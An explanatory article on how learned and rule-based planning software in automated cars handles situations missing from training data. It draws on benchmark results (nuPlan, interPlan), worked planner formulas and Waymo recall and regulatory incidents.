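# Learned driving systems in situations absent from their training data: generalisation, added experience, invariant checks and corrective responses

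## How driving software combines learned parts and written rules

The software in an automated driving system uses signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) to plan a path for the next few seconds, then controls the steering, throttle and brake to follow it. Engineers can write the instructions for this by hand or train a model on examples of driving. Developers combine the two approaches but disagree about how much of each to use.

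The disagreement matters most in situations that the training data does not cover. A *learned policy* is a trained model that maps what the car senses to a planned path or a control command. The older alternative is a *rule-based planner*, driving software whose behaviour engineers write as explicit conditions, formulas and priorities. A learned policy's *training distribution* is the range and frequency of situations in its training data, and a situation is *out-of-distribution* if it is absent from that data or extremely improbable given that data. Cars keep meeting such situations because driving has a *long tail* of very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) gives as examples road construction, a child running onto the road, an accident ahead and a driver on the wrong side.

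One argument is that a learned policy copes with new situations better than hard-coded rules do when it is combined with checks that must hold in any scene and corrective responses for when those checks fail. Judging this argument requires knowing how each kind of software handles an ordinary problem, such as a parked delivery van blocking part of the lane.

### One parked van, three designs

*Avoidance module for static objects*, part of the documentation for the open-source driving platform Autoware, sets out written rules for when a car may steer around a stationary object. The module receives a list of objects, a detailed map and the car's current path. It first checks that the object is of a type the car may steer around, that it has stopped, that it lies within a search area reaching 50 to 150 metres ahead, and that the car would pass too close to it by keeping to the current path.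 If any of these conditions fails, the documentation's table gives the result as "Never avoid it". To distinguish a parked vehicle from one waiting in traffic, the module also checks how long the vehicle has stood, how far it is from a traffic light or crosswalk, and how far it has pulled over towards the edge of the road.

The module keeps at least 0.7 metres from a parked vehicle, because a door may open, and adds up to 0.3 metres where there is room. The sideways shift is the sum of how far the van extends past the car's path, this margin and half the car's width. Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide and follows the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, and the van's near side extends 0.2 metres past that middle. With the full 1-metre margin, the shift is 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.9 = 2.1 metres, which puts the car's outer side 1.25 metres into the next lane. Without the optional 0.3 metres, it is 0.95 metres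 into that lane.

If that next lane carries oncoming traffic, a line in the settings file determines whether the car may use it. If the car has permission, it signals and checks the lane for other vehicles. If one is coming, it stops short of the van and waits. Autoware's *Planning tuning* explains that the car stops if it has neither permission nor room to pass in its own lane. An engineer can read every step of these rules, and a person chose every number in them. According to Autoware, the module is for simple situations, its rules cannot rule out collisions in complex ones, and later stages should check its output more strictly.

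A rule can also be a formula. The Intelligent Driver Model, a planner more than twenty years old which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, use as a baseline, sets the car's acceleration like this:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s₀/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s₀ a safety margin. Engineers choose the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ. When the van is far away, the last term is close to zero and the car speeds up towards v₀. As the gap shrinks, the last term grows and the car brakes. At a standstill with s = s₀, the bracket equals zero, so a car using only this formula stays behind the van until the van leaves.

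Both planners rely on another component to detect the van. In a *modular* system this component is perception, the first stage in a chain that continues with prediction (of where other road users will go), planning and control. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues observed in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) that machine learning has replaced handcrafted methods for perception and prediction but has been slower to do so for planning. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a small modular system that combines a learned network with hand-written rules. The network, trained on 2,500 labelled images, sorts each pixel of the camera picture into one of five classes, such as road, lane marking or dynamic object. The software then adds up the probability that an obstacle lies ahead. If the total exceeds a set threshold, a hand-written state machine (a program that is always in one of a fixed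 list of modes) switches from "road-following" to "hazard-stop", and the car brakes. The remaining modes cover turning left, turning right and crossing an intersection. No mode covers passing a stationary vehicle, so this car would also stay behind the van.

If the network labels a white van in low sun as road, the software does not apply its rule for vans. Information can be lost even when the label is correct. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that modular systems commonly compress moving objects into three-dimensional boxes. Such a box does not include hazard lights or an open rear door. In favour of modular systems, the survey adds that clearly defined interfaces and deterministic rules make them predictable within their established capabilities.

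The planner in a modular system can be learned rather than hand-coded. Version 2.0 of Autoware offers a learned planner that works from the map and the tracked objects, although Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* keeps the rule-based planner as the default. According to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the model can learn merging, nudging forward and giving way from human driving, so engineers don't have to code them. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, a 2023 thesis, used "modular" more narrowly and still treated hand-coded planning as part of its meaning.

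An *end-to-end* learned policy is trained to turn sensor data into driving commands as a single task. In the version that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested, a network receives the picture from a forward-facing camera, the car's speed and one of four commands (follow the lane, go straight on, turn left, turn right), and outputs steering, throttle and brake. It has no explicit test for "parked" and no written value of 0.7 metres. If the training data contains enough drivers who went round parked vehicles, the network's output in front of the van will probably resemble their driving, including the gap they left and their wait for oncoming traffic. If the data contains too few and the car handles the van badly, an engineer cannot trace the fault to a missing line of code.

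Learned policies can also pick up bad habits from the people whose driving they copy. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), people driving a simulated car tried to avoid collisions but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so a policy trained on those recordings would not learn to stop at a red light.

Companies disagree about end-to-end systems. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such systems, and reports that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, says purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. Axios adds that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo's head start. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes an intermediate design, a model that engineers train as a whole but that also outputs objects and road layout in a form other software can check.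 The model includes a *vision-language model*, which is trained on images and text and can describe a scene and reason about it in words. A vision-language model that also outputs driving actions is usually called a vision-language-action model.

Driving software combined learned parts with written rules before the present dispute began. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes a neural network that plans the whole path, followed by a thin layer of rules. If the planned path stops too close to a red light, the rules enforce the minimum distance.

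### Training and testing a learned policy

The two most prominent ways to train an end-to-end policy are imitation learning and reinforcement learning, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026). Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions of recorded expert drivers. Each training example pairs the car's sensor readings with the driver's next action, and training adjusts the network until its output is close to that action. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used about 14 hours of recorded expert driving.

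*Reinforcement learning* needs no recordings of people. The policy learns by trial and error against a score for good driving, usually in a simulator, where a crash harms no one. In the same study, the score rose with speed and with distance travelled towards the goal, and fell with collision damage and with any overlap with the sidewalk or the opposite lane. Waiting behind the van adds nothing to such a score, while going round it adds points for progress but loses some for the time spent across the line. Whether the policy learns to pass therefore depends partly on weights that engineers chose, so the method still includes some hand-written judgement.

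An *open-loop test* compares a model's plan with a recording, without letting the plan change what happens next. In a *closed-loop test*, in a simulator or on the road, the model's actions change the situations it faces next. The two tests can give different results for the same plan. If the recorded driver pulled out around a van at once and the model would wait a moment longer, an open-loop test counts the difference as error, though waiting may be safe. A slight steering mistake adds little error in an open-loop test, because the next comparison starts from the recorded position again, but in a closed-loop test the car has to continue from wherever the mistake took it.

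Much of the research uses one of two simulators, CARLA or nuPlan. CARLA renders artificial streets as camera images, so it can test perception and driving together. Its first version had one town for training, another for testing and 18 combinations of light and weather, which lets researchers keep a town or a kind of weather out of the training data. nuPlan uses recordings of real traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues recorded 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, including double parking in Boston, but left out heavy rain and night.

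Each nuPlan test is a 15-second simulation that begins from a recorded scene. According to Dauner and colleagues, the planner receives a detailed map and the correct position of every object, so the test does not measure errors in reading camera images. The open-loop score measures how closely the plan follows the human driver's path over eight seconds. In the closed-loop tests the planner drives, and the score accounts for collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. Other cars either repeat their recorded movements or react according to the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recordings. If the planner waits behind the van where the human driver went on, a following car that only repeats its recording will not brake.

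The maker of a driving system sets its *operational design domain*, the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is permitted to operate. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of a draft United Nations regulation, lists what a manufacturer must describe: geographic limits, type and condition of road, speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users to expect. A situation within this domain, such as a sofa in the road on a clear morning, can still be absent from the training data. UN News (2026) reports that the UN rules require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The argument examined here is about how learned software compares with written rules, and a system could outperform those rules yet still fall short of the human driver.

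### The argument and what would refute it

The argument has four premises.

1. New scenes largely recombine or vary familiar elements, so a learned policy carries over further than rules written for foreseen cases. A van parked beside road works in the rain may be new as a whole though the van, the cones and the rain are not. Jeremy Carlson of S&P Global Mobility, a research firm, compared such scenes for Tech Brew to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill the blanks in a ready-made story. Rules written case by case have an obvious difficulty here. Baidu's *开发者说丨Planning 模块源代码分析*, a guide to the planning code of the Chinese company's Apollo software, concedes that a planner organised by scenario may miss special ones, and its remedy is to keep adding scenarios. The premise fails if learned policies do no better than rule-based planners in the same unfamiliar scenes. It also suffers if a trivial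 change, such as an odd colour of van, upsets a policy. That would point to *shortcut learning*, relying on a cue that goes with the right action in training but is not the reason for it. And recombination may not be enough. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that collecting cases cannot work because the long tail is too long, but what he wants in its place is software that reasons about how people behave.

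2. Some conditions must hold in every scene, and software can check them without recognising what kind of scene it is. An *invariant check* is a test of this sort, applied to every planned path, for instance that the car keeps a stopping distance. Waymo's separate validation layer is one version. Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* lists checks on the vehicle's physical limits, on map boundaries the car must not cross, on traffic lights and on crosswalks. These differ in how much they take for granted. A check on physical limits needs little beyond the planned path and data about the car, but a check on traffic lights needs a correct reading of the light. If most of the useful checks depend on perception in this way, the scene that misleads the policy may mislead the check too. Scenes in which good driving breaks the condition would also count against the premise (a police officer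 waves cars through a red light), as would paths that pass every check and still end in a crash.

3. When a check fails or the system is in doubt, a response that lowers the risk is available. This *corrective response* may be braking, stopping or asking a remote operator for help. Its usual end is a *minimal risk condition*, the stable state, normally a stop, that a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Behind a parked van, stopping mostly costs time. On a railway crossing, or across the path of a fire engine, it may be the worst thing to do, and if such places make up a large share of the hard cases the premise is in trouble. It is also no use where the system is wrong and registers no doubt, because then nothing sets off the response.

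4. A developer can turn a failure into training data or a rule that repairs the whole class of cases, not only the one that occurred. Suppose a car clips the lowered tail lift of a van. A *corrective rule*, an explicit instruction added after a failure to prevent its recurrence, might demand more room behind vans with lowered lifts. The class, though, is probably everything that juts out of a parked vehicle above the road, ladders and planks included. Waymo's answer relies mainly on retraining. Software flags poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives to serve as training data, and the retrained system has to pass simulation and a safety review before it goes on the road. The evidence against this premise would be the same kind of failure returning after the repair, or a repair that spoils the driving somewhere else.

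A developer could add invariant checks and corrective responses to a rule-based planner and gain just as much from them as with a learned one. Autoware sends the paths from its rule-based and learned planners through the same validator. The advantage claimed for learning over hard-coded rules therefore has to come from how well a learned policy generalises to new scenes, and from whether retraining fixes more than adding another rule would.

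## What makes a situation new to a driving system

How well a learned policy generalises to new scenes depends on what counts as new. A situation is best treated as *unseen* if no training example matches it in the features that bear on what the car should do. Requiring an exact match would make every scene unseen, because no two camera pictures of a street match in every pixel, and a policy that coped only with exact repeats could not drive at all. An unfamiliar shade of grey does not make a parked van unseen, but a loading ramp lowered across the lane does if every van in the training data had its ramp up.

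### Unseen, rare and under-represented

The *support* of a distribution is the set of situations with a probability above zero. If a situation lies outside the support of the training distribution, gathering more data in the same way will never produce an example of it. The nuPlan recordings exclude night driving, so another ten thousand hours collected in the same way would still contain no night driving.

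A *rare* situation has a small probability, but one above zero, both on the road and in the data. It can still be unseen, because any set of recordings is finite. If each recorded trip has a probability p of containing the situation, and the trips are independent, the probability that n trips contain no example is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a situation occurs on one trip in a million, there is about a 37% chance that a million recorded trips will contain no example of it. With three million trips, the chance falls to 5%. A developer who finds no example therefore can't tell from the data alone whether the situation is rare or outside the support, meaning that the current recording process could never capture it. More driving will eventually supply rare situations. To cover situations outside the support, the developer has to change where, when or how the recording happens, or create the examples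 in a simulator. The term "out-of-distribution" covers both kinds of situation, so it doesn't indicate which remedy applies.

A situation is *under-represented* if its share of the training data is much smaller than its share of the driving the car will do. Such a situation may be ordinary on the road. Night is the extreme case for a planner trained on nuPlan, since it makes up a large part of real driving and none of the data. Recordings made mostly on weekdays would also under-represent Saturday-night crowds, though less severely.

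Bad driving in an ordinary scene does not prove that the scene was under-represented in the training data. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then moved off while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. School buses are common in American cities. The filing also mentions features designed to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, so a design choice may have contributed more than a shortage of examples.

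### Four kinds of novelty

A scene can be new in different ways, and how often it occurs does not show which. The simplest kind of novelty is *new appearance*, where a familiar thing looks unlike its training examples. For example, a parked van wrapped in mirrored film is hard to recognise because its sides reflect the street, but the car should treat it like any other parked van.

A *new arrangement* combines known objects in an unfamiliar way. For example, when a tow truck carries a car facing backwards, the driver behind sees headlights on a car that is moving away. A policy that had learned, through shortcut learning, to treat headlights ahead as oncoming traffic might brake hard for no reason. The claim that new scenes mostly recombine familiar elements is about this kind of novelty.

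With *new required behaviour*, the system detects what is there but responds with the wrong action. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes how a car on a faster road could detect water in a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross, slow down, and then fail to stop. Slowing is a sensible response to most standing water, so a system could learn it from many good examples and still respond wrongly to a deep flood. Detecting the water sooner would not fix this by itself.

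The last kind is *new meaning*, where the lane is clear but driving on is wrong. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. There may be room to pass it, but the right decision is to turn around or take another route, and Waymo's vision-language model is meant to supply the signal for that. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes another case, the rolling road block, in which a California Highway Patrol car slows traffic by weaving slowly across all the lanes with its lights on, and nobody is supposed to pass. A Waymo car tried to pass one. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he first met it, but he slowed down and stayed behind because he saw a police car swerving with its lights on.

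New meaning is also the hardest kind of novelty for invariant checks to handle. A path past a burning vehicle can pass every check for keeping a safe stopping distance, staying within the road and obeying traffic lights.

### Three hard cases

If a wall across the road were painted with a picture of the road continuing, a single forward-facing camera at the right spot would record an image that closely resembles thousands of pictures of open road. The scene is absent from the training data, but the image is well inside the training distribution, so software that looked for unusual images would not flag it. Lidar could reveal the wall by measuring a flat surface where the camera picture has depth. Cameras alone could also reveal it. A painted perspective is correct from only one position, so the picture would change in the wrong way as the car approached. Whether the wall is new to a driving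 system therefore depends partly on its sensors and on whether it compares successive frames.

The boundary between familiar and new situations can be unclear, as when some cones are missing from a closed lane. Lane closures are common, and a row of twenty cones with one missing still shows that the lane is closed. If eighteen are missing, someone may have forgotten to collect the other two. No definition of "unseen" can fix the exact point between these cases at which the evidence for a closure becomes too weak. The kind of novelty can be just as uncertain. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones closing off freeway lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone would suggest that its appearance or arrangement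 was new, while the wrong priority would suggest that the required behaviour was new, but the cars' driving would look the same from outside in either case.

An officer who waves traffic to a halt at a green light changes the meaning of the light. The objects are all familiar, and traffic law already ranks the officer above the signal, so engineers can foresee this case and write a rule for it, but carrying out the rule is harder. Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 after a collision at a manually controlled junction where something briefly hid the officer from the car, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, the car recognised the signal to stop and stopped, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of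 the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo concluded that the system had not kept to the officer's instruction while the officer was out of view.

When the car moved off, a snapshot would have shown little more than an empty junction. Only the preceding seconds made the scene different from thousands of others. Deciding whether a situation is new therefore requires looking at the recent past as well as the current scene.

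### Whether novelty lies in the scene, the data or the model

Whether a situation is new to a driving system depends on the scene, the system's training data and the measure used to compare them. Snow on the road is new to a policy trained only in Phoenix but ordinary to one trained in Oslo. If the software reduces every vehicle to a three-dimensional box, a van's open rear door can never count as new, because the box does not represent doors.

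How similar two scenes are to a learned policy depends on its internal description of them. The network turns sensor readings into a long list of numbers that describes the scene, then computes the planned path from those numbers. If two scenes produce the same numbers, the car will drive the same way in both, however much the scenes differ. The network may give a new and dangerous scene nearly the same description as a familiar one, as a camera-only system might with the painted wall, and the car then carries on with no sign that anything is unusual. It may also give a harmless variation a description far from anything in training, and the car may then drive badly.

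Whether a scene is new therefore depends on the data it is compared with and how the scene is described. To learn whether the car will notice that a scene is new, a developer has to examine the model's own description. A fair comparison between a learned policy and a rule-based planner, however, should use a description that comes from neither. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) sorted Waymo's difficult recordings into eleven types, such as construction, cut-ins and debris, and used a language model to score each scene's rarity from 0 to 100. This avoids using the tested policy's own measure of similarity, but the scores depend on what the language model rates as unusual. A high score does not establish that a scene is absent from any particular policy's training data.

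The car's own mistakes can produce novelty too, by taking it to a position on the road that no recorded driver ever occupied.

### How often a large fleet meets rare events

If a fleet makes N trips a week and an event occurs in a fraction r of trips, the fleet will meet the event N × r times a week on average. A fleet that makes half a million trips a week will meet a one-in-a-million-trips event about once a fortnight. Someone who makes 20 trips a week would wait about 960 years for it on average.

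Those roughly 26 encounters a year are enough for engineers to notice a problem, but very few to train a model on. The long tail also contains many kinds of rare event. If there were 10,000 kinds, each met once in a million trips and rarely occurring together, one trip in a hundred would include one, and the fleet would face about 5,000 a week.

Xu and colleagues classed about 0.03% of 6.39 million miles of driving logs as long-tail after an automatic search and a human review. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimates that Waymo likely drove more than 100 million miles between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, or about 3.3 million a week. If the same share applied to those miles, the fleet would cover roughly 1,000 long-tail miles a week.

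Incidents can increase without the driving getting worse. According to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, Waymo's fleet has quintupled to nearly 4,000 cars across 15 metropolitan areas. If each car makes as many trips as before, an event that used to happen every ten weeks would now happen every two weeks, even with unchanged software. Judging the driving requires the failure rate per encounter, which nobody outside the company can calculate for most kinds of scene.

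These averages also hide clustering. An event may be extremely rare over a year and common on one particular night.

### The dispute over "edge cases"

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. As the crowd went home, Waymo cars blocked intersections, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours, according to Entrepreneur, citing the *New York Times*. Several cars ran out of battery in the traffic and had to be towed, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo cars drive over lit fireworks on July 4, company investigates* (2026).

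At least two cars also drove over lit fireworks. One was empty and caught fire. The other was carrying a passenger, Rose Peterson, toward a four-way stop where a man was setting off a firework in the middle of the road, and the car drove over the firework. Waymo said that neither incident injured anyone and that Peterson's car was undamaged, according to CBS News' *Waymo looking into vehicles driving over fireworks in San Francisco*. Peterson told the *New York Times* that the car smelled as if it were burning and stalled at the next intersection.

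Street fireworks may be scarce in a year's driving data, but they are predictable on Independence Day. Maxwell (2026), in *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire*, called that night's illegal fireworks "the usual barrage". They fit the definition of under-representation better than that of rarity, at least for a car working in San Francisco on that date.

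Four days later Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of their cars interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and added, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He told developers to put resources into the problem immediately and announced meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter mentions neither the fireworks nor any company, though The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* judged that its details pointed towards Waymo.

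Waymo has publicly maintained that such incidents are part of learning to operate in harder conditions. It told CBS News that it was evaluating and learning from the events of 4 July, and in a statement quoted by WSOC-TV it blamed the gridlock on heavy traffic and unplanned road closures. When it recalled its software in November, a spokesperson told Engadget that recalls are "standard steps" as the company expands into more complex environments (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Waymo also says its cars have 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Even if exactly right, that figure does not address Morrison's complaint, because a car that holds up an ambulance may do serious harm without being in a crash.

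Part of the disagreement comes from whether encounters are counted per person or per fleet. Suppose a car meets an emergency scene once in 10,000 trips. Someone making 20 trips a week would see one about every ten years and could fairly call it rare, while a fleet making half a million trips a week would meet 50 in that week. Morrison's claim that these scenes are not rare is right for a fleet of that size, but his letter gives no count or rate of incidents, so it does not show how often the cars fail.

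The term "edge case" also conflates how often a situation occurs with whether anyone foresaw it. Entrepreneur defines it as a situation so unusual that nobody thought to program the car for it. Emergency scenes don't fit that definition. Waymo calls a vehicle on fire ahead "extremely rare", but its engineers had evidently thought of it, because the company used it as an example of what its software should handle. The definition also suits a learned policy poorly, since nobody programs such a policy for individual situations. If the policy drives into an emergency scene, the developer needs to know whether the training data contained too few such scenes, or contained plenty and the policy still did not learn what they meant.

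## How hard-coded rule systems behave in new situations

A rule-based planner decides several times a second which manoeuvre to make, how fast to drive and exactly which path to follow. Engineers usually write a different kind of rule for each decision, and each kind can fail differently in a new situation.

### Choosing a manoeuvre, a speed and a path

A state machine can choose the car's manoeuvre. Each state is a manoeuvre, such as "follow the lane", and every switch between states has a written condition. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) gave one of their planners five options: follow the current lane, merge left, merge right, overtake an obstacle, or stop and wait. A language model chose among them, but a state machine could use the same list, with a condition such as "overtake if the vehicle ahead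 is parked and the oncoming lane is clear". The car cannot perform a manoeuvre that is missing from the list, even one that would be obvious to a person.

For the speed, many planners use the Intelligent Driver Model. The version given earlier has a fixed safety margin s₀. In the full model, a desired gap s* takes its place and changes with the traffic:

s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

The desired gap is the sum of the standstill distance s₀, the distance the car covers at speed v in a chosen time T, and a term that grows with Δv, the speed at which the car is closing on the vehicle ahead. The constants a and b are the acceleration limit and a comfortable braking rate.

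A car travelling at its target speed of 10 metres per second, with a = 1, b = 2, s₀ = 2 and T = 1.5, has a desired gap of 17 metres behind a vehicle moving at the same speed and about 52 metres behind a stationary one. If the actual gap is 50 metres, the car barely slows in the first case and brakes at about 1.1 metres per second squared in the second. The formula has no term for the type of obstacle, so a horse or a fallen tree enters it as a gap and a closing speed, just as a lorry does.

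A scoring function can then pick the path. PDM-Closed, the planner that Dauner and colleagues built, applies the Intelligent Driver Model at five target speeds along three lines: the centre of the lane and one metre to either side. This gives 15 candidate paths. The planner simulates each one, assuming that everyone else keeps their present speed and direction, and scores the results. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, write the score as

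C_col · C_ra · C_mp · (w_ttc·C_ttc + w_dr·C_dr + w_sp·C_sp + w_ep·C_ep + w_cf·C_cf)

The factors in front of the bracket cover collisions, staying within the drivable area and making a minimum amount of progress. Because they multiply everything else, a path that leads to a collision scores badly however smooth it is. The terms inside the bracket, each with a weight w, cover time to collision, driving direction, speed limit, progress along the route and comfort. PDM-Closed follows the highest-scoring path, but makes an emergency stop if it predicts a collision on that path within two seconds.

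### A double-parked lorry and a solid line

Suppose a lorry 2.5 metres wide is unloading in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, next to a row of parked cars. A solid centre line forbids crossing into the oncoming lane. To pass the lorry with a gap of 0.7 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide has to cross that line by 2 metres.

The first possible failure is that no rule applies. The overtaking rule covers parked vehicles, which engineers often program the software to recognise partly by how far they have pulled over. This lorry has not pulled over, so the software may class it as traffic, although a person would see from the open doors and the man with the trolley that it is unloading. The state machine then stays in "stop and wait" until the lorry moves, which could take half an hour.

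Recent research planners have the same gap. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built planners whose path search goes around stationary vehicles. The exception is a vehicle standing in the centre of the lane and pointing along it, which might only be waiting in traffic. The unloading lorry fits that description, so getting past it would depend on a later stage that makes smaller departures from the path.

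The second failure is a conflict between rules. If an engineer adds a timer so that the software treats the lorry as parked after a minute, the overtaking rule requires the car to go round it, but the solid-line rule forbids this. If the solid-line rule always takes priority, the car stays where it is. If overtaking takes priority after a minute, the car will also pull out around a queue at a level crossing. The engineer can write an exception for level crossings, but then has to anticipate temporary traffic lights, ferry ramps and school gates. The conflict remains with a scoring function, which turns the priority into a ratio of weights that somebody probably tuned on other scenes.

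The conflict does not arise in PDM-Closed, because none of its candidate trajectories passes the lorry. The car must move 2.85 metres sideways to pass, but the candidates reach only one metre, so each either stops behind the lorry or hits it. RAD, a planner by Ghosh and colleagues, adds the centre lines of neighbouring lanes to the options, including lanes with oncoming traffic, and recalculates the available routes at every step. When it detects a blockage, it also reduces the penalties for driving in the wrong direction or off the permitted area. RAD could therefore pass the lorry, using a written rule about when other rules may be relaxed. The remaining difficulty is detecting the blockage, since RAD must still distinguish an unloading lorry from a queue.

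### From nuPlan to interPlan

Rule-based planners did much better in early closed-loop comparisons than most researchers expected. Dauner and colleagues trained learned planners on about 177,000 nuPlan scenarios and compared them with rule-based planners on 1,118 others, the Val14 set. With reactive traffic, the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 and the plain Intelligent Driver Model, also rule-based, scored 77. PlanCNN, the best learned planner, scored 72. A hybrid version of PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. Its learned part adjusted only the points on the planned path more than two seconds ahead, but nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the learned part did not affect how the car drove in closed loop.

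Dauner and colleagues acknowledged the limits of this result. PDM-Closed could not change lanes, its scoring function closely resembled the benchmark's own metric, and none of the tests used unfamiliar towns or new types of scenario. Replaying the human driver's recorded path scored only 80 with reactive traffic, so the planner's score of 92 does not show that it drove better than a person.

Hallgarten and colleagues then tested the planners on rarer scenes without retraining them. Their benchmark, interPlan, adds obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to nuPlan recordings. It has 80 scenes, ten for each of eight types, including construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and overtaking through the oncoming lane. A car scores zero for a scene if it gets stuck behind an obstacle or causes a crash.

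PDM-Closed fell from 92 to 42, and the best learned planners reached 25. PDM-Closed scored 74 for squeezing past parked vehicles but only 9 for overtaking, because it passed just one of the ten vehicles, in a scene with no oncoming traffic. At accident sites it stopped and scored zero. The only existing planner tested that earned any points there was DTPP, a learned planner, which changed lanes before it reached the crashed cars. The planner that Hallgarten and colleagues built, in which a language model chose the manoeuvre, scored up to 20. In the lane-change scenes PDM-Closed never reached the lane it needed but never collided, while several learned planners crashed or left the road, a difference that would matter more to a passenger than the scores suggest.

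Researchers have since tried much stronger planners on the same tests. The table gives scores with reactive traffic. Test14-hard consists of nuPlan scenes chosen because PDM-Closed does badly in them. The figures come from the work by Look and by Ghosh and colleagues, from *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) and from *SAH-Drive* (2025).

| Planner | Kind | Val14 | Test14-hard | interPlan | Source |
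|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | rules | 77 | 62 | 31 | Dauner and colleagues; Ghosh and colleagues |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 75 | 42 | Dauner and colleagues; Ghosh and colleagues |
| Lattice planner | rules | 90 | 79 | – | Look |
| RAD | rules plus recorded path shapes | – | 81 | 72 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 82 | 69 | 25 | Pei and colleagues |
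| PLUTO | learned | 78 | 60 | 48 | *SAH-Drive* |
| LAD | learned, with a language model | – | 71 | 40 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| ExecDiffuser | learned, with checks | 87 | 75 | 38 | Pei and colleagues |
| RAD-LAD | rules and learning | – | – | 74 | Ghosh and colleagues |

Learned planners have improved since 2023, but the largest gain on interPlan came from better rules. The rule-based planner RAD scores 72, and combining it with the learned planner LAD adds only two points. ExecDiffuser scores only 38, although its design is close to the one the argument supports. It rejects candidate paths that leave the drivable area or lead to an imminent collision, and makes a controlled stop if none remains.

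Other combinations of rules and learning have done better on Test14-hard than on interPlan. *MISTY* (2026) reports a score of 82 on Test14-hard for a planner that generates candidate paths with a learned model and selects among them in the style of PDM-Closed. In *SAH-Drive*, adding PDM-Closed to PLUTO raised PLUTO's score from 60 to 81 on Test14-hard, but only from 48 to 49 on interPlan.

RAD's designers could study interPlan and add the manoeuvres that PDM-Closed lacked, so its score of 72 reflects rules that had already been repaired and is weak evidence of how rules cope with scenes nobody foresaw. RAD also draws on a library of path shapes from human driving, so it is not purely hand-written. The table leaves out GIGAFLOW, which *Mosaic* (2026) names as the state of the art among learned planners.

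The simulated traffic may also make rule-based planners look better than they are. The other cars in nuPlan's reactive tests follow the same formula that generates PDM-Closed's own candidates. *nuPlan-R* (2025) used more realistic traffic and found that rule-based planners no longer had an advantage. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that simplified traffic can favour planners that count on others to yield.

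### The case for rules

Engineers can read a rule-based planner's code to find out why it failed. In interPlan's jaywalking scenes, PDM-Closed scored 48, while the much simpler Intelligent Driver Model scored 66. Hallgarten and colleagues traced part of the difference to the two-second horizon PDM-Closed used to compare speeds. In two scenes, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that horizon. In a third, the planner swerved around the pedestrians at speed when it should have waited. An engineer can then change the horizon and run the scenes again.

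Engineers can also repair a written rule without harming the system's other behaviour. RAD gained the ability to change lanes without getting worse at ordinary driving. Ghosh and colleagues report that it beats PDM-Closed on Val14 as well.

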